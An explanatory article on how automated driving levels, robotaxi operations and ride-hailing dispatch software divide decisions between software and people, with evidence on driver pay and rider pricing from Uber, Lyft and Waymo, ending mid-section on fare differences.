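# Human oversight of automated vehicles and ride-hailing dispatch systems

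## What do these systems decide, and what is left to people?

Ride-hailing companies such as Uber and Lyft sell car rides through a phone app. Their dispatch software matches riders with vehicles, sets fares and drivers' pay, and influences where vehicles wait. For most of the industry's history, people did the driving, but two technologies have begun to change that. Driver assistance steers the car and controls its speed while a person watches the road and remains the driver. An automated driving system does the whole driving task within set conditions, with no person watching the road. A robotaxi uses such a system to carry paying passengers without a human driver.

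Human drivers still do nearly all of this work. Uber (2026) reported 4.06 billion trips in the three months to the end of September 2026, about 300 million a week, and expected to have about 700 fully driverless vehicles on its platform by the end of the year. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, put its volume in November at over half a million trips a week, in a statement that appears in Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). Uber's count includes deliveries, but even if only a third of its trips carried passengers, it would have about 200 times Waymo's volume. Much of Waymo's business is in California, where it provided roughly 357,000 rides a week in September, according to calculations from the state regulator's data in Hubbard's *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026). Baidu (2026) reported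 that its Apollo Go service completed 3.2 million fully driverless rides in China and elsewhere in the first quarter of the year, or about 250,000 a week.

### One ride in three forms

A rider crossing a city might get a human driver through a ride-hailing platform, the same driver using driver assistance, or a robotaxi. In the table below, software "decides" a step when its output takes effect without a person confirming it, and "proposes" a step when a person must still approve it.

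| Step | Driver on a platform | Same driver, with driver assistance | Robotaxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Software sets the fare; the rider takes it or leaves it | The same | The same |
| Match | Software proposes; the driver accepts or declines | The same | Software decides |
| Route | Navigation software proposes; the driver decides | The same | Software decides, within limits that the company and regulators set |
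| Speed | The driver decides | The driver picks a speed; software holds it and keeps a distance from the car ahead | Software decides |
| Manoeuvre | The driver decides | Software steers; the driver watches and corrects | Software decides, at times with advice from a remote worker |
| Stopping place | Rider and driver settle it between them | The same | The rider names the place; software picks the spot |
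| Handling trouble | The driver | The driver, at once | Software stops the car; remote and support staff help |

Pricing and matching hardly depend on who drives. Software already did most of that work when every car had a driver, and the rules it uses to match and pay drivers are a separate subject. Driver assistance changes two rows of the table, speed and manoeuvre. It can steer, accelerate and brake, but the driver must still watch the road and remains responsible for the same things as before.

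A robotaxi has no driver in the car, but passengers and remote staff still have a role in the ride. According to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a filing to California's transport regulator, passengers can move the pick-up or drop-off point in real time, sound the horn, and signal an urgent need for help through a prompt on the in-car screen. If something interrupts the trip, a support agent can arrange a replacement. The software also requests help from Waymo's remote staff. Hubbard's figures for the third quarter show 161,824 stops in California at which these staff helped a car, about 4 for every 100 rides.

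The passenger's screen never shows the decision about where a car goes between fares. A human driver makes that decision, with whatever encouragement the dispatch system supplies, while the operator's systems make it for a robotaxi. This driving is a large part of what robotaxis do. In that quarter, 47.9% of the miles Waymo drove in California had no rider aboard, up from 41.1% the quarter before. Hubbard's possible explanations include a fleet that grew faster than demand and cars positioning for new territory, but he says the data are not enough to determine which is right.

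People also set the limits within which the software decides. Waymo's staff can restrict where and when some or all of its cars operate, based on the time of day, road features or weather. The state can also impose limits. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred driverless Waymos from freeways on 11 November 2026. According to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026), losing freeway access could significantly change a robotaxi's routes, the length of its rides and how its prices compare with those of Uber or Lyft. The order changed many routes, although no official chose the route for any particular passenger.

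### Who watches the road, and who is the fallback

People usually describe how driving is divided between a person and an automated system using the six levels in J3016, a document from the engineering standards body SAE International. An early SAE summary chart, *Automated Driving*, distinguishes the levels by whether a person or the system steers and controls speed, monitors the road, and performs the fallback. The fallback is taking over the driving, or stopping the vehicle, when the system fails or reaches the limits of the conditions it can handle.

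| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who is the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Person | Person | Person |
| 1 | Person and system share the work | Person | Person |
| 2 | System | Person | Person |
| 3 | System | System | Person, when the system asks |
| 4 | System, in limited conditions | System | System |
| 5 | System, wherever a person could drive | System | System |

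The most important boundaries in this table are between Levels 2 and 3 and between Levels 3 and 4. At Level 3, the system takes over watching the road from the person, which is why Level 2 counts as driver assistance and Levels 3 to 5 count as automated driving systems. At Level 4, the person is also no longer the fallback. The evening ride is at Level 0 with an unaided driver, Level 2 with driver assistance, and Level 4 in a robotaxi.

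At Level 3, the person need not watch the road while the system is driving, but still has demanding duties. Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* gives the example of a feature for slow, dense traffic on divided highways. When the traffic clears or the highway is about to end, the system alerts the driver in time to resume driving, so the driver must stay ready to respond. *Level of Driving Automation*, a summary by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, adds that the person must also notice relevant failures elsewhere in the vehicle and work out whether and how to bring the vehicle to a safe-enough stop.

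Descriptions of Level 4 differ on whether a person may take over. The Alliance says the driver "is not allowed to intervene". But Waymo also runs its automated cars with trained drivers who may take over whenever they like, and Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* lists trips on which nobody needs to drive but a person may if they want. The looser reading is better, because a Level 4 system does not need a human fallback, and the designer or operator decides separately whether to let a human step in anyway.

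SAE International's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines each level by the roles the design assigns to the person and the system, not by how well the system performs. A Level 2 feature that goes a month without needing a correction is still Level 2, because its design relies on somebody watching. Similarly, a robotaxi doesn't lose its Level 4 classification by driving into a closed lane. The levels describe features rather than vehicles, so one car can be at Level 2 on the motorway and Level 0 on a residential street.

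### The conditions of operation, and the stop

The limited conditions in which an automated driving system is meant to work, including roads, speeds and weather, are called its operational design domain. The maker proposes this domain, which can be broad. Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) covers freeways, city streets, rural roads, parking lots and driveways, at all speed limits and all hours, in rain and fog, inside a mapped area of California. The main exclusion is widespread snow or ice on the road. Within the domain, the system adapts to conditions, for instance by tending to drive more slowly as fog thickens.

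According to the same document, if a car meets conditions outside its limits, the system should be able to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that a person or the system brings the vehicle to when it cannot or should not continue its trip. For example, a robotaxi that detects ice covering the road ahead should look for somewhere to pull over and stay there.

A limit only works if the software can tell that the car has reached it. Waymo recalled its whole fleet of 3,871 cars after seven of them drove between the cones into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area in May 2026. According to the recall filing, as quoted by Freedom Bunker, the cars might enter construction zones at speed, in part because they failed to recognise them. Waymo's statement of conditions does not exclude construction zones, and excluding them would have done little to stop a car that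 did not recognise the cones as a closure.

Stopping does not guarantee that a car in difficulty is safe. In *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) distinguish "minimal risk" from "safe", because the least risky stop available may still carry more risk than people would accept. They cite their own earlier simulation of a remotely driven car that loses its connection on an urban road and brakes in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. They varied how hard the car braked and how quickly the following driver reacted, and concluded that, on their assumptions, this strategy could be considered unsafe. The simulation covered only one manoeuvre and does not measure how often real robotaxis stop badly.

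### Three kinds of oversight

People oversee the software on such a ride at different moments, and the moment governs what they can do about a mistake.

*Approving each action* means that the system acts only after a person agrees. When the dispatch system proposes a rider to a platform driver, the match goes ahead only if the driver accepts. The driver's decision can only be as good as the information on the screen, and it usually has to be quick. Nobody could supervise steering this way, because the corrections come too fast.

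In *watching and intervening*, the system acts unless a person stops it. Drivers using Level 2 assistance do this, as do safety drivers, employees who sit in an automated vehicle and can take over. Waymo lets its trained drivers take over at their discretion at any time, for safety, to comply with traffic law, or out of regard for what it calls "community values". They are more likely to take over in atypical traffic. This form of oversight requires constant attention from one person for each car.

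*Setting rules or reviewing afterwards* takes place away from the ride. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), dated 14 August, approved Waymo's updated passenger safety plan before anyone had requested the rides it would cover. The freeway order of 11 November was a review after the event. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* dates the incidents that triggered it to 5 and 6 November. They involved three cars in a closed construction zone, then one that tried to pass police vehicles holding back traffic. The regulator acted in less than a week, which is quick for a regulator but too late to protect anyone working in the construction zone on the 5th. However, its order covered every driverless Waymo on every freeway in the state, at a lower cost than using safety drivers to do the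 same.

These arrangements can replace one another. Waymo told CBS News that it would keep testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). In effect, review after the fact had revealed a problem, and the company went back to having a person in each car for freeway driving. It is easier to tell whether a person has a place in the process than whether any of these arrangements amounts to meaningful human control, in which the system responds to relevant human reasons and somebody can answer for what it does.

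### Handing over a task, and having one's choices steered

So far the subject has been delegation, in which a person or a company gives software a task to do. Software can also steer people's choices. The person still decides, but the software changes what she is likely to choose through prices, defaults, information or design, without ordering her to do anything. A rough way to tell delegation from steering is to imagine the software gone. Somebody else would have to do a delegated task, while a person whose choice had been steered would still choose, but might choose something else.

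A single ride can involve both automated driving and automated dispatch. In Dubai, Uber offers Apollo Go's driverless cars alongside ordinary ones. Riders can select an "Autonomous" option to improve their chances of getting a driverless car, but the standard UberX option also includes these cars by default, so a rider who chooses it out of habit may get one without seeking it. Financial incentives can also influence riders' choices. Popa (2026) reports in *Waymo launches a $29.99/month subscription for its most frequent robotaxi riders* that the subscription gives frequent riders priority matching, free cancellations and 10% credits. Subscribers can still use a rival's app, but these benefits give them a new reason to stay with Waymo.

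Delegated tasks and steered choices need different checks. When software does a delegated task badly, it usually leaves evidence, such as a car in a closed lane or a passenger at the wrong address. Software can steer a rider into a choice against her interest without leaving such evidence, because she still accepted the fare and the car still came and took her where she asked. To judge the steering, a reviewer would need to know what she would have chosen at another price or from another opening screen, and cannot learn that from the record of that one ride.

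## How do dispatch systems steer drivers?

People who drive for Uber or Lyft decide when to open the app, where to wait and which trips to accept. The dispatch system steers those decisions through the trips it offers each driver, the pay for each trip and the details it shows before the driver accepts or declines.

### Choosing a driver for each rider

According to Uber's *Matching riders with drivers*, the company at first matched each rider immediately with the closest available driver. This worked well for most riders but left some with long waits. For example, suppose driver A is 2 minutes from rider 1 and 3 minutes from rider 2, while driver B is 4 minutes from rider 1 and 9 minutes from rider 2. Rider 2 asks for a car a few seconds after rider 1.

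| Method | Rider 1 | Rider 2 | Total pick-up time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest car, one rider at a time | Driver A, 2 minutes | Driver B, 9 minutes | 11 minutes |
| Both riders considered together | Driver B, 4 minutes | Driver A, 3 minutes | 7 minutes |

Considering both riders together saves 4 minutes overall, but rider 1 waits twice as long. The second row comes from a method called batched matching, which both Uber and Lyft use.

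*A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) describes how Lyft does this. Every few seconds, the software gathers all the riders without a driver and all the available drivers. It discards pairings that are not worth considering and gives each remaining pair a weight that measures how good the match would be. It then chooses the set of pairs with the highest total weight, using each rider and each driver at most once. In symbols, it maximises the sum of *w*ᵢⱼ*a*ᵢⱼ, where *w*ᵢⱼ is the weight for rider *i* and driver *j*, and *a*ᵢⱼ is 1 if they are matched and 0 if not. If only short pick-ups mattered, the weight could be 20 minus the pick-up time in minutes. The first row of the table would then score 29 and the second 33, so the software would choose the second. In that case, the set with the highest total weight also has the shortest total pick-up time.

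Estimates of pick-up time have to account for roads and traffic, since a car across a river may be close on the map but a long drive away. The platform must also decide how long to collect requests before matching them. *Dynamic Batching of Online Arrivals to Leverage Economies of Scale* (2023) describes how collecting requests for longer gives the software more pairings to choose from but makes the earliest riders wait longer. Riders left unmatched in one batch go into the next. *Timing the Match* (2025) proposes software that learns to decide when to run each match based on current conditions, instead of using a fixed interval.

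Sending the nearest car can also make a shortage of drivers worse. When few cars are free, the nearest may be far away, and a driver on a long pick-up can't serve anyone else. This leaves fewer drivers for the next rider, whose pick-up is then even longer. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, describes an algorithm by Erhun Özkan and Amy Ward that avoids some of these matches by taking expected demand into account, though some riders wait slightly longer.

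In 2021 Lyft rolled out software that also considers what happens after a trip. It continually estimates how much a driver at a given place and time can expect to earn from then on, and uses the estimate to help set the weights. For example, a trip to an airport that is short of drivers may be worth matching quickly because it puts a driver where riders need one. Lyft tested the change with several weeks of switchback experiments, which alternate between old and new software in the same market. Azagirre and colleagues, nearly all of them current or former Lyft staff, report that the new software let drivers serve millions more riders a year and brought in over $30 million a year in extra revenue.

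The choice of weights matters a great deal to drivers. The simple version adds up pick-up times and leaves out the minutes a driver spends without a match. The software can therefore make excellent matches by this measure even when the street is full of drivers who are earning nothing.

### Offers, surge maps and bonuses

Rosenblat and Stark (2016), in *Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries*, gave an early account of how Uber asked drivers to accept or decline ride requests. Over nine months in 2014 and 2015, they collected about 1,350 items, mostly from five online forums for drivers, and interviewed seven drivers at length. Drivers had about 15 seconds to accept a request, and the app showed neither the destination nor the fare. In Savannah, Georgia, the minimum fare was $5. Uber deducted a $1 fee and at least 20% of the rest, which left the driver at most $3.20 before fuel and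 other costs. One driver in Raleigh said he might drive 15 minutes to take someone half a mile.

Hiding the destination makes it harder for drivers to refuse people who are going to particular neighbourhoods. A time limit on answering protects the rider, since the request can't go to another driver until the first one answers. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *A Matching Mechanism to Reduce Uber/Lyft Customer Wait, Improve Revenue*, drivers take an average of 10 seconds to decline a trip, so if the first 12 drivers in an airport queue refuse a poorly paid one, the rider has lost two minutes. But both design choices also make it difficult for drivers to tell a good trip from a bad one. Uber added pressure by requiring high acceptance rates, such as 80% or 90%, and could suspend or remove drivers who cancelled too often.

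Platforms have since moved towards upfront offers, which state the pay for a trip before the driver accepts it. This removes much of the guesswork about a single trip. It also lets the platform price each offer separately, and drivers cannot check that price against a published rate per mile. On a call with investors in February 2024, Uber's chief executive described the aim as "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver", with drivers' preferences and behaviour helping to determine which trips they get.

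Surge pricing influences where drivers go. When requests in an area exceed the available cars, the software temporarily raises fares there and colours the area on the driver's map. The higher price is meant to attract drivers, but going there doesn't guarantee them a surge fare. Rosenblat and Stark note that the rider's location determines the surge rate, so a driver who enters a zone with fares at 3.5 times the normal rate may get a request from a neighbouring area at 1.5 times. Sometimes drivers converged on a zone and their arrival ended the surge. Experienced drivers on forums told new ones not to chase the surge. There was also some evidence at the time that surge pricing mostly moved drivers who were already working, without bringing many more onto the road.

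Uber also sent drivers messages about demand it only expected. Drivers who tried to log off could see a notice that demand was very high in their area, and emails told them to prepare for busy weekends. One driver complained that a night Uber had billed as the biggest of the year was dead, and a support agent replied that the company based its predictions on previous years' data and could never be fully accurate. The messages described forecasts and live demand in much the same language. This seems to be their most serious problem, since a driver deciding whether to go home needs to know which one she is seeing.

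Next-trip offers arrive before the current trip has ended. They can spare the driver an unpaid wait, especially when the next rider is close to the drop-off point. They also remove the pause between trips, when she might decide to stop working. To stop after the current trip, she has to decline the offer or tell the app beforehand that this trip is her last.

Trip-count bonuses have their strongest effect on a driver who has nearly earned one. Suppose each trip pays $9 and a driver gets an extra $60 for completing 20 trips in a week. At the start of the week, she can expect to average $12 a trip if she completes all 20. Once she has completed 17, the last three would earn her $27 in ordinary pay plus the $60, an average of $29 a trip. She gets no bonus if she stops at 19, so the twentieth trip alone is worth $69, and the twenty-first is worth $9 again. A short trip counts as much toward the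 bonus as a long one, so near the threshold she has good reason to accept offers she would normally refuse.

Other incentives are more like a work shift. The hourly guarantees that Rosenblat and Stark describe typically required a driver to accept 90% of requests, complete one trip an hour, stay online for at least 50 minutes of every hour and keep a high rating. Uber didn't disclose how it chose the drivers it invited. Ratings also affected how drivers treated passengers. Some drivers handed out bottled water and phone chargers, and tried to judge whether each passenger wanted to talk.

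Rosenblat and Stark acknowledge that people who post on forums may have stronger opinions or more problems than other drivers. Their study is therefore poor evidence of how many drivers minded what the app did, though it is good evidence of what the app did. They argue that Uber could exercise "soft control" because it knew far more than its drivers about demand, fares and the rules, while describing itself as a neutral intermediary.

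The dispute became more public in 2017, when the *New York Times* published Noam Scheiber's investigation of Uber's behavioural techniques under a headline that called them "psychological tricks". Manne (2017) wrote a critical reply whose title gives the opposing view, *How Uber uses innovative management tactics to incentivize its drivers*. Firms have always used pay and encouragement to influence workers, so a bonus with published terms is fairly easy to defend. A warning about demand is harder to defend if the driver cannot check it.

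### What happened to Uber drivers' pay in Britain

*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) uses Uber's own records of 258 British drivers and more than 1.5 million trips made between 2016 and 2024. Unlike forum posts or interviews, these records can show how a dispatch system affects earnings over several years.

Until early 2023, Uber's British fares depended on distance and time, and Uber kept a fixed share, at first 20% and later 25%. Uber introduced dynamic pricing in London in February 2023, and drivers' accounts suggest that it covered the rest of the country by that summer. Under dynamic pricing, the passenger's fare and the driver's pay vary independently. Both depend on the pick-up and drop-off points, the time, the chance that somebody will cancel, and other factors that Uber does not disclose. Uber also stopped showing drivers what passengers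 paid and barred drivers from asking.

Drivers helped design the study. The researchers worked for two years with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps gig workers obtain their data, and two of the researchers regularly spent days in its office. European and British data protection law entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds on them, and Worker Info Exchange requested this data on the drivers' behalf. Uber typically answered with 40 to 45 files per driver. The team removed names and other direct identifiers, then took sample graphs to a session with 15 drivers to find out what was worth measuring.

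The drivers' concerns shaped the analysis. They wanted hourly pay to include the time they spent waiting for a job, as an employment tribunal had said it should. One driver called the graph that included this time "the real line". They also suspected Uber was taking more than the 25% it claimed. Some believed the software ignored them for a while after they turned down trips, so they accepted trips they did not want. The study doesn't establish whether the software did this.

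| Measure | Before dynamic pricing | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pay per hour, including waiting for jobs | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Pay per hour, only driving to pick-ups and on trips | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's share of the fare, mean | 25% | 25% |
| Uber's share of the fare, median | 25% | 29% |
| Left for Uber after driver pay, per hour on a trip | £8.47 | £11.70 |

The pay figures compare the year before the change with the year after. They are adjusted for inflation but don't deduct drivers' costs, such as fuel, insurance and maintenance. Pay fell by 14% when waiting time is included and by 3% when it isn't, so most of the loss came from drivers spending more of their time waiting. Together, the two measures imply that the share of working time spent on trips or driving to them fell from about 60% to 53%. In most months since 2023, these drivers have spent more time waiting for the next job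 than carrying passengers.

The University of Oxford's *New Oxford research reveals Uber’s algorithmic pricing leaves drivers and passengers worse* (2025) reported that Uber's commission had risen from around 25% to 29%. The 29% figure is the median, and the mean did not change, which is what Uber had claimed. But Uber can collect a larger share of total fares even if its mean share per trip stays the same. If it keeps 15% of a £10 fare and 35% of a £30 fare, its mean share is 25%, but it collects £12 of the £40, or 30%. Binns and colleagues think something like this happened, because Uber's share was higher on more expensive trips. Uber kept over half the fare on some trips and lost money on others because the driver's pay exceeded the fare.

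The money left for Uber per hour rose by 38%, but dynamic pricing probably does not explain all of that. The "before" period runs from January 2020 to February 2022, and Uber's commission was still 20% for the first of those years. The researchers couldn't use the following year because the meaning of a field in Uber's data had changed. The figure also leaves out Uber's other costs.

The university's announcement also quotes Binns as saying that the more a customer pays, the less the driver earns per minute. The evidence comes from sorting trips by the share of the fare that Uber kept. Trips with a large Uber share had higher fares and lower driver pay, but sorting this way would tend to produce that pattern even if fares and pay were unrelated, because Uber's share is large when the fare is high relative to pay. Sorting trips by fare would be a fairer test.

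Of the 114 drivers with records for the full two years around the change, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more. Their average hourly earnings fell from £18.52 to £17.07. The two groups had earned similar amounts beforehand, and neither their hours nor their years of experience clearly explained the difference. The drivers who did better tended to accept slightly more of the trips that Uber offered.

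The finding on predictability is the weakest. The researchers trained statistical models on one year's trips, using over 60 facts about each trip, and tested how well they predicted pay in another year. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and a score below 0 is worse than always guessing the average. Models trained on 2021 scored 0.84 for 2022, while models trained on 2022 scored −54 for 2023. Binns and colleagues conclude that drivers' accumulated knowledge of which trips pay well may have lost its value. But models trained on 2023 scored 0.89 for 2024, so pay under the new system also had patterns that drivers could learn. Some much older models did well too, with those trained on 2017 scoring 0.79 for 2023 and those trained on 2019 scoring 0.83 for 2024. These results are hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that data from before 2022 predicted pay poorly. There was a sharp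 break between 2022 and 2023, but it isn't clear how much of it drivers would have noticed.

Uber has about 100,000 drivers in the UK, and the 258 in the sample had all signed up with an organisation that campaigns for gig workers, so they may have had more trouble with Uber than most. They were also somewhat younger than London's private hire drivers as a whole, though close to the age profile in an earlier study that used Uber's own records. More importantly, the study had no comparison group of drivers who stayed on the old system. Passenger demand, traffic and the number of drivers all changed over the same period, and drivers in the workshop blamed a recruitment drive for their longer waits. Binns and colleagues say that their design can't isolate the effect of dynamic pricing on pay, waiting or predictability. They attribute only the variation in Uber's cut directly to the new system.

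In TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study* (2025), an Uber spokesperson said that the company did not recognise the figures, that its UK drivers had taken home over £1 billion between January and March 2025, up on a year earlier, and that every driver gets a weekly breakdown of what Uber and the driver received. None of this rebuts the finding on hourly pay. Total earnings can rise while hourly pay falls if more people drive or they work longer hours. The weekly breakdown, which Uber introduced around the end of 2024, is an improvement, but it shows only an average, not the split on each trip.

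Other evidence supports this but isn't conclusive. The GMB union told TaxiPoint that its members had reported declining earnings since dynamic pricing began (*GMB Union backs call for action on Uber's dynamic pricing model*). According to a separate study quoted in Slashdot's *Researchers Accuse Uber of Using Opaque Algorithm To Dramatically Boost Its Profits* (2025), Uber's share of fares rose from about 32% when upfront pricing began to more than 42% by the end of 2024.

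### Where and when drivers earn more in Chicago

A driver's income also depends on where the trips are. Chicago requires ride-hailing companies to report their trips and publishes the records, which cover 200,000 to 300,000 trips a day. *Uncovering Disparities in Rideshare Drivers' Earning and Work Patterns* (Dang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) used these records to compare parts of the city between 2018 and 2023.

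In 2019, riders paid about $60 per hour of driving in the central area, 7% to 13% more than in the cheapest area. By 2023, they paid over $95 per hour in the central area, 30% to 40% more than on the Far Southwest Side. Payments per hour rose steeply in early 2021, then levelled off and fell behind inflation.

The city removes drivers' identities from the data, so Dang and colleagues had to simulate working days. Their program started with a random trip and looked for another that began within 15 minutes and one mile of where the first ended. It kept adding trips until it found no more or reached a limit of 8 hours or 25 trips. The researchers did this for one August week in 2019 and another in 2023, then grouped the simulated drivers by when, where and how they worked.

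In 2023, a group that made many airport trips took in about $46 an hour, including an assumed 15-minute wait for each trip. A group that worked largely on the South and Far Southeast Sides took in about $27. The paper's text gives this group's low figure as $12.74 an hour, but its results table lists $12.74 as the amount per trip. The researchers found no equivalent South Side group in 2019. Groups that worked late in the evening or overnight often made more per hour than those that worked through the day.

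All these amounts are what passengers paid, including tips, fees and the platform's cut, so drivers received less. The 15-minute wait assumed everywhere may also be too short for airports, where queues can be long. If so, the airport group's advantage was smaller than it looks.

The study provides good evidence that the value of an hour's driving came to vary more across the city, but much less evidence of why. Dang and colleagues raise the possibility that matching software repeatedly sends some drivers to poorly paid areas, but their data don't show which offers drivers received or declined. A driver who lives on the South Side and prefers to work near home would look the same in the data as one whom the software kept there.

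### The case for these tools

The case for batched matching is strong. Long pick-ups waste riders' and drivers' time, and Lyft's experiments compared its new software with the old in the same markets. Lyft ran these tests itself, and they are stronger evidence that the new software increases completed trips than that it improves driver pay. Still, each extra trip gives some driver an extra fare, and going back to sending the nearest car would probably benefit no one.

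The argument for surge pricing and bonuses is that a platform that lets drivers choose their own hours can't put them on a night shift, as a taxi company can. It needs another way to get cars onto the road at two in the morning, and paying more at that hour is an obvious one. In a 2015 survey that Uber commissioned, which Rosenblat and Stark cite, 85% of drivers agreed that flexibility was a major reason for driving. This shows that they valued flexible hours, but not how much pay they would give up to keep them. Only slightly more than half of the drivers who joined in 2013 were still active about a year later. Some of the others may have found the work disappointing, and some may have wanted only a few months of it.

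Uber could let drivers choose their own hours and still show them the destination, the passenger's fare and Uber's share before they accept a trip. Colorado has passed a law requiring platforms to show drivers the fare, distance and direction in advance. The drivers in the Oxford workshop don't seem to have objected to guidance itself. One wanted Uber to advise drivers which hours to work so that they would spend less time waiting, and another complained that the company invested heavily in AI but not in tools for drivers.

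The hardest conflict is over how many drivers should be on the road. More drivers mean shorter waits for riders, but if the platform pays only for trips and the drive to the pick-up, drivers bear nearly all the cost of sitting idle. Binns and colleagues suggest prearranged hours, arguing that demand is largely predictable. This would reduce unpaid waiting, but drivers would lose some of the freedom that Uber says attracts them. Paying for waiting time would give the platform a reason to limit the number of drivers online, and probably to restrict when they could log in.

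### How drivers push back

Drivers resist in large part by finding out what the app doesn't show. On the forums that Rosenblat and Stark studied, they shared screenshots and compared notes on when to trust surges. Some kept their own trip logs. After a passenger complained about the route, Uber cut one driver's pay for a trip by about half. The driver, who worked near Austin, Texas, sent Uber dash-cam footage of the passenger directing him turn by turn, and the company restored the money. In Britain, drivers asked passengers what they had paid, and one learned that he had received £32 of a £64 fare. Uber has since banned such questions.

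Drivers also try to use the rules to their advantage. Some refuse cheap trips in the hope that a surge will begin. Uber treated this as "surge manipulation" and warned one driver that further passenger complaints could lead to deactivation, the suspension or closure of his account. Passengers tried to avoid surge prices by placing the pick-up pin just outside a surge zone, then phoning the driver with their real location.

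In a coordinated log-off, drivers try to create a surge. Those waiting near an airport, for instance, go offline at the same time so that the software registers a shortage and raises the price. They then log back in and take the more expensive trips. The tactic works only if most of the drivers nearby take part, and any who stay online can collect the higher fares without giving anything up. It may also fail because the price can fall as soon as the drivers return, just as surges sometimes vanished when drivers rushed towards them.

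Pooling data is slower, but it lets drivers check whether Uber treats them all the same way and whether its share of fares has changed across the workforce. One driver's records show only his own earnings, so the 258 drivers in the Oxford study could find this out only by combining their files. Getting those files often took complaints to regulators and help from lawyers, which few drivers could arrange alone.

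## How do ride apps and robotaxis steer riders?

Dispatch systems steer riders as well as drivers, mostly through the booking screen. After someone enters a destination, the Uber or Lyft app lists several kinds of ride, each with a fare and an estimated arrival time, and usually highlights one. The rider can choose another, check a rival's app or take the bus, but if she just confirms, she gets the ride the company highlighted.

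### The booking screen

The order of the options and the highlighting probably matter most to people in a hurry. In Dubai, where UberX includes driverless cars by default, they can affect whether a rider gets a human driver. An outsider can't tell from the screen whether a company lists a ride first because most people want it or because the company earns more from it. To learn how much the order matters, someone would have to show different layouts to similar riders and compare what they book, which only the company can easily do.

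Ride apps may also steer riders by understating wait times. If the app shows a 4-minute wait and the car takes 9, the rider has usually stopped looking at alternatives by the time she finds out. One late car isn't proof of bias, because traffic also causes errors. But over thousands of trips, unbiased estimates should be too short about as often as they are too long, so cars arriving late far more often than early would suggest a biased estimate.

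Both companies have also offered lower fares to riders who agree to wait longer. The longer wait gives the matching software more pairings to choose from. Suppose a ride costs $20 now or $17 in 15 minutes. A rider who takes the discount is accepting $3 for the wait, or $12 an hour, and her choice gives the company some evidence of how she values her time.

Ride apps suggest pick-up points that are a short walk from the rider. Walking to the corner can save the driver a loop around the block and get everyone moving sooner. But the walk isn't worth it for someone with a suitcase or a bad knee, who has to notice the suggestion and move the pin to avoid it.

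An upfront fare is a single price that the rider sees before booking. She knows roughly what she will pay, but the fare alone doesn't show whether the price is higher than normal. Uber's app once displayed a surge multiplier, so riders who saw 1.8 knew that the price was well above normal. A rider who sees only a fare of $27 can't tell that it is high unless she remembers that the trip usually costs $15.

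### How riders respond to price

The effect of a higher fare is hard to measure because surge prices rise when many people want a ride. Riders shown 2 times the normal fare may be keener to travel than riders shown 1.2 times, so comparing their booking rates would mix up the effect of price with the effect of demand.

Cohen, Hahn and colleagues got round this in *Using Big Data to Estimate Consumer Surplus* (2016) by using the way Uber rounded its price multiplier. As Marginal Revolution's *What is the social value of Uber?* (2016) explains, Uber calculated a precise multiplier and then rounded it, so 1.249 became 1.2 and 1.251 became 1.3, although market conditions were almost identical. Riders on either side of the cut-off therefore saw different prices for a reason unrelated to them or the market. Economists call this kind of comparison a regression discontinuity.

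Suppose a trip that normally costs $10 costs $12 just below the cut-off and $13 just above it, an increase of 8.3%. If 60 out of every 100 riders book at $12 and 57 at $13 (invented figures), bookings fall by 5%. The price elasticity of demand is the percentage change in bookings divided by the percentage change in price, here about −0.6. Repeating the comparison at other cut-offs gives the elasticity at several points along the demand curve, which relates each price to the number of rides people would take.

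The researchers used these elasticities to estimate consumer surplus, the difference between what riders were willing to pay and what they did pay. Someone who would have paid $18 for a $12 ride has a surplus of $6. If *D*(*x*) is the number of rides people would take at price *x*, the surplus at price *p* is the integral of *D*(*x*) from *p* upwards. Cohen and colleagues used almost 50 million observations to estimate that UberX riders in four US cities gained $2.9 billion in 2015, or about $1.60 for each dollar they spent. On average, a rider who paid $10 would have paid up to $26. The researchers' rougher estimate for the whole country was $6.8 billion.

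The rounding makes this good evidence of how riders responded to small price changes near the cut-offs. The surplus figure needs more evidence, because it depends on the whole demand curve, including prices that few riders saw. It also measures what people would pay at the moment they want a car. Someone standing in the rain at midnight may accept a very high fare, but if Uber didn't exist, she might have booked a taxi that afternoon. CityLab (2016) noted that the estimate omits effects on traffic and the taxi industry's response to Uber. Marginal Revolution makes the opposite complaint, that the method misses the value of having Uber available on days when one doesn't use it. Two of the five researchers were economists at Uber, according to the University of Chicago.

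Lam and Liu (2017), in *Demand and Consumer Surplus in the On-demand Economy*, put the gain at 72 cents per dollar spent, less than half the estimate above. They collected prices and waiting times from Uber and Lyft in New York City and built a model in which riders could switch to taxis or public transport. They attributed 64% of the gain to dynamic pricing, and found larger gains at places and times that taxis and public transport had served badly. The two studies cover different places and use different methods, so including the option to switch may explain only part of the difference between their estimates.

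### Do different riders get different fares?

A consumer surplus is also money that a company could try to collect by charging each rider close to the most she would pay. Critics suspect that Uber and Lyft are doing this. For *Different Prices for the Same Ride*, a 2026 investigation by the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports, about 175 volunteers looked up the same rides, generally within six minutes of one another and often within the same minute.

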